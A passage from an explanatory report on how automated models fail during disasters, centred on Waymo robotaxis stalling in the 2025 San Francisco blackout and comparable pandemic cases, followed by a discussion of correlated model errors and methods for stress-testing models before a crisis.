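San Francisco has no authority to regulate robotaxis. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether companies may carry paying passengers in them. Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission to address. The city asked the CPUC to make companies write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, consult local agencies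 about the plans, and test them in joint exercises if the agencies wanted to.

The California DMV acted first. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, published on 28 April 2026, announced that companies must respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials may also order driverless cars to keep out of an area. According to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, a company must direct its fleet to leave such an area within two minutes of receiving an order, and violations can lead to permit restrictions or suspension. The rules partly implement an existing state law, so they were not simply a response to the blackout.

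These requirements address the city's complaints more directly than the problems that caused them. A 53-minute call spent mostly on hold would now be a clear violation. But a company could answer the phone in 30 seconds and still take half an hour to move a car that was boxed in by traffic or waiting for an overloaded remote assistant. Cummings argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to govern how companies use remote assistance.

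CPUC took a narrower approach. Waymo applied in January to extend its passenger service to more of California, and San Diego's public transport agency objected, citing the blackout as an example of how stopped cars could block its buses and trams. In May, CPUC staff asked Waymo how it would protect passengers during major disruptions, and Waymo described its response teams, measures for limiting disruption and communication with passengers. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026) approved the expansion on 14 August. CPUC staff found that Waymo had answered their question, and rejected the agency's objection because they considered safe driving on public roads a matter for the DMV. They checked that the safety plan covered the required topics, which is a much weaker test than trying the plan in a simulated blackout.

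In September, a CPUC commissioner proposed the first new rules from the proceeding in which the city had made its requests. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026) covers exemptions, suspended permits, airports, vehicles built without driver's controls, and the public description of where and when each company's cars may operate, but not emergency planning. The proceeding remains open. SFCTA planned to use a federal grant to develop emergency procedures with Waymo and other agencies.

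In November 2026, the DMV banned Waymo from California's freeways for reasons other than the blackout. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones and that one had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic.

### Later disruptions

As of early December 2026, no blackout of similar size is known to have tested Waymo's changes, but two other events had disrupted its service in San Francisco. In one, over the Fourth of July holiday, cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). Neither the new alert nor the blackout setting would help a car with an empty battery.

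On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in the Bay Area. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through the water. According to an entry in The Machine Record's online incident register, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, Waymo said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at about 11 a.m. The smaller fleet meant that fewer cars could get stuck or need help at the same time. This was closer to what Koopman had recommended, although a company has more time to prepare for a forecast storm than for a substation fire.

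## What the cases share and when a model makes a disaster worse

The six questions from the study of industrial accidents make the robotaxi blackout easier to compare with the four pandemic cases.

| Question | French electricity | Instacart | US credit scores | Sepsis alerts | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | National lockdown, March 2020 | Panic buying, March 2020 | Job losses and payment relief from spring 2020 | COVID-19 admissions, spring 2020 | Blackout, December 2025 |
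| Input route | Workplaces closed, but the calendar and weather looked normal | Past purchases no longer showed what was on the shelf | Lenders reported many unpaid loans as current | COVID-19 patients' readings resembled those of sepsis patients | Dark signals led cars to ask remote staff for confirmation |
| Model error | Average error rose from 1.4% to 4.8% | Found rate fell from 93% to 61% | Some scores too high for the borrower's risk | 43% more alerts from 35% fewer patients; number of false alarms unknown | 1,593 stops of two minutes or more; number due to the blackout unknown |
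| State of the barriers | Experts still corrected forecasts by hand | Shoppers still reported missing items | Some lenders fell back on the same scores | Nurses had less time for checks | Remote staff and emergency hotline both overloaded |
| Consequence | Cost unknown | Missing groceries; cost unknown | Newer credit cards went bad sooner; role of the scores unclear | Effect on patients unknown | Cars blocked an ambulance and a fire unit |
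| Recovery | Error fell to 3.1% after a month | Found rate back to about 85% by early June | Missed student-loan payments reappeared in 2025 | Michigan paused its alerts and later restored them | Service resumed the next day |

In all five cases, the software kept running much as its developers had designed it to, while the disaster changed the data or workload it handled. The consequences are the least certain part of the table. Researchers and companies counted errors, alerts and stops, but San Francisco is the only case in which anyone documented specific delays to people who needed help.

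### Differences between the cases

People noticed an error quickly if it made trouble for them. Stopped cars blocked streets, and Michigan's excess sepsis alerts gave nurses more work. The prompts that Pennsylvania's cancer model failed to send were harder to notice because their absence caused no immediate trouble. Similarly, an inflated credit score causes no trouble until the borrower stops paying.

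How quickly outcomes arrive limits how quickly anyone can repair a model. French electricity meters showed the true demand almost at once, and Instacart's shoppers reported empty shelves all day. Instacart could discard all but ten days of its training data because those days contained many outcomes. A lender that kept only ten days of records would have almost no defaults to learn from, since a borrower may take up to two years to default.

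Whether a model makes a disaster worse depends more on how many copies are running than on how many companies own one. Thousands of lenders see the same credit scores, and many hospitals ran the same sepsis model. Waymo is one company, but its roughly 1,000 cars in San Francisco ran the same software and relied on the same remote staff, so they all needed help in the same hours.

The clearest harm came where the disaster had weakened the safeguards around the model, rather than where the model's error had grown most. EDF's average error more than tripled, but its experts were still working and nobody has documented any harm. Waymo's cars crossed thousands of dark traffic signals, but some blocked emergency crews because the remote staff and the hotline were overloaded at the same time. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and part of the contrast may arise only because a blocked ambulance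 is easier to document than wasted electricity.

### Which models were failure multipliers

A model is a failure multiplier if relying on it did more harm than the available alternative would have done. A large error isn't enough to show this, because the alternative may have been even less accurate, and because an error in one direction can do little harm even when the same error in the other direction would be dangerous. The alternative must be something the organisation could have used at the time, which excludes methods that researchers tried on the data afterwards.

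**EDF's model for forecasting French electricity demand probably didn't make the disaster worse.** Its average error in the first month was 4.8%, compared with 5.4% for the simplest alternative in the study. It also forecast too much demand, which wastes money but is less likely to cause a shortage than forecasting too little. Nobody has published what the errors cost, so this judgment is based on the model's accuracy, not on measured harm.

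**Instacart: unknown.** Without its predictions, Instacart could have relied on the stock data that retailers sent about once a day. Shoppers would probably have found an even smaller share of the items, but the app might have hidden fewer products that were on the shelf. Nobody compared how many groceries customers would have received with and without the predictions. Software that orders stock is more likely to make a disaster worse, because it can magnify a surge in sales, but nobody has measured how much it did so in 2020.

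**There is no evidence that credit scores added to the pandemic's harm.** For car loans, recent scores identified risky borrowers better than pre-pandemic scores, which lenders could have used instead. Lenders who kept a fixed cut-off accepted riskier borrowers than before, but they could have used the same scores to accept only a fixed share of applicants. Any added harm would therefore have come more from the cut-off rule than from the ranking. Harm is also hard to define here, because a loan that loses money for a bank may have helped a family through a bad year or left it with a debt it couldn't repay.

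We don't know whether the sepsis alerts helped or harmed patients, because nobody compared patients whose nurses received the alerts with similar patients whose nurses did not. The alerts may have distracted nurses from sicker patients, in which case Michigan was right to turn them off, or they may have pointed busy nurses to cases they would have missed. Nobody made this kind of comparison for the Pennsylvania cancer model either.

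**Waymo's cars probably made the disaster worse by delaying emergency crews.** A human taxi driver can usually pull over for an ambulance without asking anyone. Waymo suspended its service about 40 minutes after a car blocked the ambulance, and could have done so earlier. An earlier suspension would not have prevented every blockage, because empty cars would still have had to cross dark junctions to park, but fewer cars would have been on the road when requests surged. Whether the delays injured anyone is unknown. A full comparison would also count the passengers the cars took home while the city's light rail ran a reduced service.

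### Three further incidents

A disaster can remove the people who check a model's decisions, as happened in content moderation when the pandemic sent most of YouTube's reviewers home in March 2020. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company could either remove only what the remaining reviewers could check or let its software remove more videos and accept more mistakes, and that it chose the latter. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that removals rose from 5.6 million in the first quarter to 11.4 million in the second, and appeals from 166,000 to 325,000. YouTube reversed about half of the appealed removals, up from a quarter, so the known mistakes rose from about 0.7% of removals to 1.4%. The true share is probably higher, because few people appealed, though Axios' *YouTube removed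 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) notes that 42% of the removed videos had never had a viewer. These precise figures come from YouTube itself and show that wrongful removals increased, but they don't show whether the software was a failure multiplier, because nobody estimated the harm from the videos that would otherwise have stayed up. By September, YouTube was bringing more reviewers back, according to Tubefilter (2020).

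During the Skirball Fire in Los Angeles in December 2017, officials said that some drivers using navigation apps to avoid the fire had ended up in neighbourhoods that were burning and under evacuation orders. KPCC's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017) suggests that the apps may have favoured these streets because they were empty and nobody had sent the apps the borders of the evacuation zone. An empty street usually allows a quick journey, but these were empty because the residents had fled. Officials at roadblocks turned cars back, according to Slate's *Can You Trust Waze During an Emergency Like the California Wildfires?* (2017). The evidence consists of statements by officials and posts by drivers, which make the bad directions credible but don't show how many people followed them. None of these accounts mentions an injury, and nobody compared these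 drivers with others who relied on road signs or the radio. In CNET's *California wildfires* (2017), a police spokesman clarified that drivers could use the apps, but with caution anywhere near the fires. Waze has since added a feature that steers drivers around evacuation zones, although it warns that the app may still send them through a zone that is changing quickly.

During the Pacific tsunami warnings of July 2025, chatbots gave wrong answers while the correct information was available elsewhere. After a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center issued a warning for Hawaii at 2:43 p.m. local time on 29 July. The warning remained in force until after 10:30 p.m., but The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025) reports that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, told users that the centre had cancelled it at 3:23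 p.m. Grok gave another user the correct answer four minutes after the false claim. Users' screenshots make the evidence against Grok fairly strong. The evidence against Google's AI summaries is weaker, because it rests on users' posts, and one critic had added "+ai" to a search to make a summary appear. Beaty's *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that* (2025) says the official warning reached phones around the Pacific Rim, though Businger (2025), an atmospheric scientist at the University of Hawaiʻi, says official communication had its own problems that day. Anyone who trusted Grok over the warning would have been in more danger if the waves had been large. The waves caused no major damage, and there is no evidence that anybody stayed on the coast because of a chatbot.

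All three incidents fit the view that barriers matter as much as the model's error, but none supplies the missing measurement of H(alternative). H(alternative) will be harder to measure if the official alternative also depends on a chatbot. In October 2026, an emergency manager in Alabama published an incorrect, chatbot-made graphic of where Hurricane Isaias might bring dangerous winds. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) attributes this account to an expert who heard it from a meteorologist, so the details are second-hand. The same expert believes many emergency managers already use such tools, even though most agencies forbid it.

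### When many models make the same mistake

If many firms make independent forecasts, some guess too high and others too low, and much of the error cancels. It cancels less if the firms use the same model or data. Suppose N forecasts have errors that are zero on average, each with variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. Then

variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

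The first term shrinks as more forecasts are added, and the second stays the same.

Suppose several electricity suppliers each expect their customers to use 1,000 MW, with a typical forecast error of 50 MW. The table gives the typical size of the average error per supplier.

| Number of suppliers | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Partly shared errors (ρ = 0.5) | Identical errors (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
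| 1 | 50 MW | 50 MW | 50 MW |
| 10 | 16 MW | 37 MW | 50 MW |
| 100 | 5 MW | 36 MW | 50 MW |

If ten suppliers each have a typical forecast error of 50 MW, their total error is typically 158 MW when the errors are independent and 500 MW when they are identical. If a lockdown makes every forecast 100 MW too high, the ten suppliers together buy 1,000 MW that nobody needs. Adding more suppliers doesn't help, because they all err in the same direction. Each supplier's error is twice its usual size, but the total error is more than six times the usual total for independent forecasts.

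Most of the recent measurements concern large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. On a second set of answers, from 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. Buying from several suppliers may therefore provide less protection than it seems to.

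Running several copies of one model provides very little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of copies of the same model. If independent forecasters are the standard, N correlated ones are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

which for ten copies is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4. A simulated market of ten such copies answered 67.6% of questions correctly, no better than the 70.2% of a single copy working alone.

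Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven LLMs the same 64 trading scenarios. The gap between an asset's price and its true value explained part of each trade. The rest was correlated across models, so averaging over any number of such models would remove only about half of its variance. In a simulated market where traders received accurate information about the asset's value, adding more LLMs brought the price closer to that value. When every trader also received comments claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30% too high, a market made up entirely of LLMs had pricing errors five to seven times the baseline. Agreement between models therefore helped when the shared information was right but did damage when it was wrong. Ross and colleagues measured the correlation directly, but the market results come from a simulation, and they leave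 open whether the same happens in other fields.

In theory, shared models can cause trouble even without a disaster. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that a group of firms can make worse decisions overall by adopting the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what any one firm would use alone. In hiring, for example, an applicant whom the shared algorithm underrates has no second chance at another firm. Kim and colleagues used real CVs to simulate hiring by 20 firms that each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen LLM, about 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with fewer than 1% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Part of that gap may be legitimate, because firms that all judge applicants correctly will also reject many of the same people.

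Two recent papers question how much of this is a problem. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that whether models agree "too much" depends on how one assumes independent models would behave, and on which models and questions one includes. For instance, if one wrong answer is much more plausible than the others, even unrelated models will often choose it, so a third is too low a baseline for their agreement. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) casts doubt on the claim that a single shared algorithm makes people more likely to face rejection everywhere. But it accepts that several algorithms provide more information than one if each is as good as the shared one. That condition matters in a disaster, because more patients may die if a hospital replaces a shared sepsis model with a worse one of its own, even though the hospital gains independence.

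None of these studies measured how errors spread across firms in a real disaster. The closest evidence is that sepsis alerts rose together at 24 American hospitals after the first COVID-19 cases, and that credit scores rose for lenders throughout the country. In both cases, many users of a shared system received similarly shifted outputs, but neither case shows what would have happened if those organisations had used a variety of models. Bholat and colleagues' warning about banks that buy the same model is therefore plausible but still a conjecture.

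Outsiders often can't tell which organisations share a model. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) points out that companies reveal so little about how they build their systems that shared components are nearly impossible to identify. It suggests checking instead whether different systems reject the same people. Even when this reveals an overlap, no single organisation is responsible for it, and one acting alone can't always remove it. One advantage of sharing is that a single repair can reach every user. Waymo could update its whole fleet, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model three years after the second came out.

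### How failures could spread through infrastructure

Errors can also spread between systems that do different jobs. *SoK* describes a hypothetical attack in which a manipulated demand forecast leads a grid operator to schedule the wrong power stations, trips protective equipment and causes outages in other services. It also says that automated systems could pass on such an error faster than people could investigate it. An accidental forecast error could in principle spread the same way, but the French forecasts of 2020, which were far too high, are not known to have caused any outage.

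There is little research on such cascades. Of the 226 sources that *SoK* reviews, 157 concern the new capabilities that AI gives attackers and defenders, and only 23 concern failures that spread between systems. *SoK* calls this evidence comparatively sparse and warns that the number of sources does not indicate how often something happens. The San Francisco blackout is a small real example. A substation fire led to stopped robotaxis, which delayed emergency crews elsewhere in the city. Because the chain stayed within one city, it is weak evidence about whether larger cascades are likely.

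### What gets reported

Failures attract more attention than models that keep working. Suppose 1,000 models go through a disaster and 100 of them fail badly. If journalists and researchers write about 50 of the failures and 10 of the 900 models that hold up, 83% of the published cases are failures, though the true share is 10%. Counting reports instead of incidents distorts the picture further. The AI Incident Database, which collects news articles about harm from AI, reprints Slate's piece on navigation apps as one of 22 reports about the same incident. That count reflects how widely the press covered the Los Angeles fires, not how many drivers went the wrong way.

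Other biases work in the opposite direction. The public may never learn of silent errors, such as the patients the cancer model missed. Companies have reasons to publish their recoveries and hide their failures, and most of the accounts from retailers and software vendors came from the companies themselves. A disaster can also leave people too busy to take measurements. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020) explains that Facebook could not estimate how much violent or sexual content remained on its site that spring because it had prioritized removing harmful content over some of its measurements. San Francisco's transport staff likewise said there were more robotaxi incidents than they had time to record.

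The most useful evidence on how often models fail comes from studies that also counted the models that kept working. In the Bank of England's early survey, only 35% of banks said their models performed worse. In Lee's tests of supply-chain models, coverage barely changed on one task and collapsed on another. Both suggest that results varied widely, and neither supports the claim that a disaster makes most models fail. But they cover only banks and supply chains, so we can't use them to estimate a failure rate for hospitals or cars.

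Some systems held up on one measure while failing on another. American credit scores kept ranking borrowers well even as the odds of repayment at each score changed. Facebook, which had also sent its reviewers home, removed or otherwise acted on 22.5 million hate speech posts in one quarter, up from 9.6 million the quarter before. Its software found 95% of these before users reported them, up from 89%. Rosen credits improved technology and its extension to more languages. These figures don't measure how many of the software's decisions were correct. In the same quarter, Facebook acted on fewer posts about suicide and self-injury, for which it relied heavily on human reviewers.

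Others recovered quickly. Instacart's model regained most of its lost accuracy in under three months, and EDF's unmodified model became more accurate after the first month of lockdown as French behaviour moved back towards normal. Such recoveries limit the total harm, but they help less when the harm occurs quickly. A grocer can put up with a poor forecast for several weeks, whereas an ambulance crew behind a stopped car needs it to move within minutes.

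## Stress-testing a model before the disaster

When harm can occur within minutes, a team has no time to repair a model after a disaster starts. A stress test measures in advance how a model or system performs under severe but plausible conditions. The team chooses scenarios, builds data to represent them, and runs the model and then the whole system on those data. It compares the results with pass marks it set beforehand.

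### Choosing the scenarios

A past crisis makes a convincing test scenario because nobody can dismiss it as implausible. An electricity company can replay March 2020, and a robotaxi company can replay the San Francisco blackout. The robotaxi company should use its current fleet size in the test, because Waymo's confirmation checks had worked well in smaller outages. The weakness of replaying a past crisis is that the next disaster may be different or worse.

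For events that have not happened yet, a team can write a scenario with people who know the field, such as nurses, grid engineers or shop managers. The scenario has to state in numbers how the data would change. For example, "planned admissions fall by a third, laboratory results arrive 12 hours late and a quarter of the nurses are ill" is specific enough to simulate, but "a bad flu season" is not. Someone should check the numbers against records, because experts can misremember, as long-serving employees at Arkema did when they underestimated past floods.

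A team can also start from an outcome it could not accept and work out which conditions would cause it, which banks call reverse stress testing. Suppose a robotaxi company wants to avoid an ever-growing queue of cars waiting for remote help. Its staff can answer eight requests a minute and already receive four for ordinary reasons, so dark traffic signals can add at most four. The company has 1,000 cars, each car reaches one signal a minute, and one dark signal in ten leads to a request. If a share s of the city's signals goes dark, they add

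1,000 × s × 0.1 = 100s requests a minute,

which exceeds four once s is above 4%. The company now knows that an outage affecting more than one signal in 25 would overload its staff, and it did not have to estimate how likely a blackout is. At Arkema, the same approach would have started from a loss of cooling and led to the height of the generators.

### Holding out a whole crisis

To replay a past crisis, a team trains the model only on data from before the crisis began, then tests it on data from the crisis. The team must also choose the model's inputs and settings without using any of the later data. *ERP-RiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial-risk models, sets aside the final period of each dataset before any training begins.

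Picking test days at random would defeat the purpose, because some lockdown days would end up in the training data. *Beyond IID* (2026), which compares 11 models on 142 datasets, shows how much the split can matter. Two datasets contained groups of related records, and the correct test kept each group entirely in either the training or the test data. Splitting the records at random instead changed the ranking of the models considerably. The new ranking's agreement with the correct one was 0.49 for one dataset and 0.60 for the other, on a scale where 1 means the same order.

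A team whose records contain no crisis can train a model without the most unusual part of its ordinary data, then test the model on that part. *ControlledShifts* (2026) does this for models that predict the paths of moving objects. It describes each recorded scene by a chosen characteristic and withholds the extreme cases for testing. All the scenes come from the same collection in the same format, so the chosen characteristic is the only thing that changes. An electricity company could withhold the days when demand was furthest below what the weather and calendar would suggest.

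The team also has to decide whether to update the model during the test. *Predicting Credit Spreads and Ratings with Machine Learning* (2025) reports that machine learning models beat a traditional credit rating model from 2020 to 2022. But the researchers trained them on a moving six-month window, so for most of that time the models had already trained on pandemic data. This is a fair test of how a regularly updated model performs, but it reveals little about the first weeks of a disaster. Testing the model with and without updates, and reporting the first weeks separately, would cover both.

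A crisis hold-out is the only one of the four methods that includes changes nobody thought of, because it contains the real changes in the inputs, the outcomes and how people recorded them. It can therefore expose concept shift. However, one crisis is only one example, and its labels may be wrong. A lender that tests a model on 2020 and 2021 would check its predictions against credit records that left out many missed payments. The hold-out should also cover the entire crisis. In Lee's supply-chain study, the first months of the pandemic did not show which models would fail later. And if a team keeps adjusting the model until it does well on the crisis, the result no longer shows how the model would handle a new one.

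### Reweighting towards the worst-off share

A disaster can make a model's difficult cases more common. To estimate the effect, a team can give those cases more weight in the existing test data. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, define the worst average error over any group that makes up at least a share α of the population:

W_α = min over η of { η + (1/α) × E[max(μ(Z) − η, 0)] }

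Z stands for the attributes that define the groups, such as age and region. μ(Z) is the average error for cases with those attributes, and E is the average over the whole population. The formula amounts to sorting the cases from highest to lowest expected error and averaging the top share α. The minimizing η is the expected error at the boundary of that share.

Suppose a model's customers fall into four segments that make up 70%, 20%, 8% and 2% of the total, with error rates of 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%. The average error is

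0.70 × 2% + 0.20 × 5% + 0.08 × 10% + 0.02 × 30% = 3.8%.

The worst-off tenth consists of the two smallest segments, and its average error is

(0.08 × 10% + 0.02 × 30%) / 0.10 = 14%.

With η = 10%, the formula gives the same answer: 10% + (1/0.10) × 0.02 × (30% − 10%) = 14%. If a disaster made the whole customer base resemble that tenth, the error would almost quadruple.

| Worst-off share of customers | Average error |
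|---|---|
| 100% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 5.6% |
| 20% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 5% | 18% |
| 2% | 30% |

The calculation also works in reverse. If the highest acceptable error is 10%, the smallest share that meets this limit is 18%, so the average error is at most 10% in every group that makes up at least 18% of customers. Li and colleagues call this share α* and treat it as a certificate of robustness. A smaller α* is better because the guarantee then covers smaller groups.

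The true error of each segment is unknown in practice, so Li and colleagues estimate it. They split the records and train a second model on one part to predict the first model's error from the attributes. They use the second model to find the cases with the highest predicted error in the other part, then correct for the second model's mistakes. Simply averaging the largest individual errors would mostly pick out cases where the first model's error was large by chance.

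The team chooses α and the attributes. For example, Li and colleagues tested models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. To protect patients of every race aged 50 or over, they set α to 5%, the share of the smallest such group. The loss (here the squared error) for the worst-off 5% was up to six times the average for both simple and complex models, so the test gave no reason to prefer a complex one.

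A second test used the worst-case figure to compare four models that classify land use in satellite images. On images taken up to 2013, their accuracy was nearly equal, at 59 to 61%. DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, but CLIP WiSE-FT did much better in the worst case. CLIP WiSE-FT was also the most accurate on images from 2016 to 2018, at 56% compared with 51 to 53% for the others, and on images from Africa, at 38% compared with 31 to 33%. The worst-case test therefore identified the best model for the later period without using any data from it, although this is a single comparison of four models.

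Reweighting cannot test a model on inputs that are missing from the data. The invented bakery had one wet weekend day in 28, so it could give that day more weight and discover the error of 40 loaves. If its records had contained no wet weekend days, reweighting would not have revealed the error.

Reweighting the inputs doesn't test concept shift either, because every record keeps its old outcome. However much weight the bakery gives to dry weekdays, the records for those days still have 100 customers, so the team won't learn from the test that only 40 come when the offices close. A team can include the outcome among the attributes. Li and colleagues did this for the satellite images, and the worst-case results became much worse. This changes how often each outcome occurs with each input, but it still uses only combinations already on record.

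This is a serious limitation for data in tables, such as sales, credit and hospital records. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) compared 172 pairs of training and test data from eight real datasets and found that concept shift was the most common kind of shift. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes this to factors missing from the table. An image contains nearly everything a person needs to label it, but a row of sales data may not show that the offices are closed.

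### Shifting named variables by set amounts

The records on which a model performs worst may not resemble anything a disaster could produce. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, give the example of a model that predicts disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. A team that selects the 20% of testing decisions that are worst for the model ends up simulating a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

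They propose that the team instead name the variable that changes and limit the size of the change. For laboratory tests, the rule could be

new log-odds of a test = old log-odds + δ.

In the simulation, half the patients are sick, and doctors test 73% of the sick patients and 27% of the healthy ones. Setting δ = −2 lowers these rates to 27% and 5%, as might happen when patients are afraid to visit a clinic. The team can estimate the effect of this drop by reweighting existing records. Each tested sick patient gets a weight of 0.27/0.73 = 0.37, and each untested one gets 0.73/0.27 = 2.7. The weights for healthy patients are calculated the same way from their own testing rates.

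This shift raises the share of untested patients who are sick from 27% to 43%, so a missing test becomes a less reliable sign of good health. A model that has learned to treat it as such a sign, as Pennsylvania's cancer model probably had, will miss more sick patients. The method can therefore test a model against some kinds of concept shift, provided the team knows which habit or policy might change. In the simulation, a small rise in testing slightly improved the model's predictions, a large rise made them worse, and a fall harmed them more than a rise of the same size.

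When many variables could change at once, a team can search for the most harmful combination. Thams and colleagues approximate the average loss after a shift by

L(δ) ≈ L(0) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

where δ is now a list of changes, and g and H describe how the loss starts to rise or fall as conditions move away from normal. They then find the δ of limited size that gives the highest loss. They tried this on a program that guesses gender from computer-generated faces, with 31 possible changes to features such as baldness and lipstick. The worst combination reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%. None of 400 random combinations of the same size did as much damage, so trying a few arbitrary scenarios can make a model seem safer than it is.

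The approximation is most accurate for small shifts, but disasters often cause large ones. For a large shift, it is safer to specify the change and calculate its effect directly. The weights can then become so uneven that a few records determine the result. Like all reweighting, this method also cannot produce inputs that nobody has recorded. Thams and colleagues warn that a good result can create false confidence if the team has overlooked an important change.

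To test a model on conditions that its existing records don't cover, a team has to create new records. *ERP-RiskBench* adds types of fraud absent from the training data, and separately changes the amounts of money, the mix of suppliers and the processing times. Each scenario has an identifier and a fixed random seed so that others can repeat it. To test its model on closed offices, the bakery could take its records of dry weekdays and subtract 60 from the number of customers, though the result depends on whether 60 is a realistic guess.

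### Breaking the data feeds

Leest and colleagues describe six common faults in the software that prepares a model's inputs and how to reproduce each one in old data with known outcomes.

| Fault | How to reproduce it | Severity in their experiments |
|---|---|---|
| One input goes missing | Blank it out and fill the gap as the live system would | 50% or 100% of rows |
| A link between two tables fails | Blank out all the inputs from one table together | 25% or 50% of rows |
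| A stored summary is out of date | Replace it with an older version | 7 or 14 days old |
| A live stream falls behind | Delete the latest events and recalculate the inputs | Delays of up to 10 or 20 minutes |
| A conversion rule changes | Apply the new rule to the old source data | One input in every row |
| An update reaches only some records | Use the new rules for some rows and the old ones for the rest | 50% of rows |

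A sensor stuck on one reading is an extreme case of outdated data, and a team can simulate it by repeating a value such as "dry" for a month.

A team with little time should first break the inputs most closely related to the outcome. *TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) removed inputs from 12 datasets, replaced them with their average or most common values, and found that losing the inputs most closely related to the outcome did the most damage. On tasks with two possible answers, the accuracy of LightGBM, a widely used program based on decision trees, fell by 6.5% of its original value when a fifth of the inputs were missing, by 19.2% when two-fifths were missing and by 35.3% when all were. The percentage fall can mislead because it leaves out how accurate a model was to begin with. NODE, a neural network, lost only 0.9% of its accuracy when a fifth of the inputs were missing,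 but it had started as one of the least accurate models.

Cheng and colleagues chose the missing inputs at random for these figures. A disaster is more likely to remove inputs that share a power supply, a building or a supplier, so a team should also test removing those together. It should also test broken feeds in combination with real changes in behaviour, because a fault that is normally harmless may do a lot of harm when customers behave as they do in a crisis.

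Delayed or masked labels do harm only when someone uses them, so the test has to include retraining. The team takes old data, delays or alters the outcomes as the disaster might, and runs its usual retraining. It then compares the new model's predictions with the true outcomes. For the bakery, this would reveal the harm of retraining on sales from the flour shortage.

The four methods would have caught different problems in the bakery's flood:

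| Method | Wet weekends | Offices closed | No flour | Weather stuck on "dry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out an earlier flood | If that flood brought them | If that flood closed offices | Only if someone recorded unmet demand | If the station failed then too |
| Reweight the records | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shift named variables | Yes | If the team guesses how far demand would fall | No | No |
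| Break the feeds | No | No | If the test includes retraining | Yes |

### Results from tests on real shifts

Researchers have also built public collections of real shifts for testing models. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) presents 15 tasks in which the training and test data come from different groups, such as regions or types of patient. The accuracy of a well-tuned standard model fell by between 1.25 and 34.49 percentage points depending on the task, including 6.05 points in predicting sepsis and 22.58 points in predicting whether people would repay a home equity loan. These falls are probably larger than those from a typical shift, because Gardner and colleagues chose only tasks on which accuracy fell measurably.

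In a comparison of 19 methods, including several designed to withstand shifts, none consistently beat the standard models. Accuracy before the shift and the change in how common the outcome was together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy after it. A stress-test scenario should therefore specify how much more or less common the outcome becomes, for example how many more borrowers default. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 45 methods in 90,000 configurations and likewise found that methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones, so an organisation that buys one still needs to run stress tests.

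Tabular foundation models, the newest models for tables, don't solve the problem either. They are pretrained on many tables and can make predictions for a new one from examples, without further training. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them on three of Gardner and colleagues' tasks. Most ranked cases less well after the shift, though a few improved slightly. The AUC, the ranking measure also used for the sepsis models, fell by 0.003 to 0.060, depending on the type of shift.

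These losses look small next to the 22.58 points of accuracy lost on home equity loans, one of the three tasks, but both the models and the measure were different. A model can rank borrowers almost as well as before while its cut-off between good and bad risks is in the wrong place, as happened with American credit scores during the pandemic. A stress test should therefore measure both the ranking and the errors at the cut-off the organisation uses.

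*Beyond IID* found that foundation models were competitive on datasets of up to 100,000 rows. They did worse than traditional models on larger datasets and on groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital or country. Several of the researchers work for a company that develops foundation models, which makes the unfavourable results more credible. The study didn't examine disasters, but a crisis can also present a model with people from groups absent from its training data.

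### Testing the people and equipment around the model

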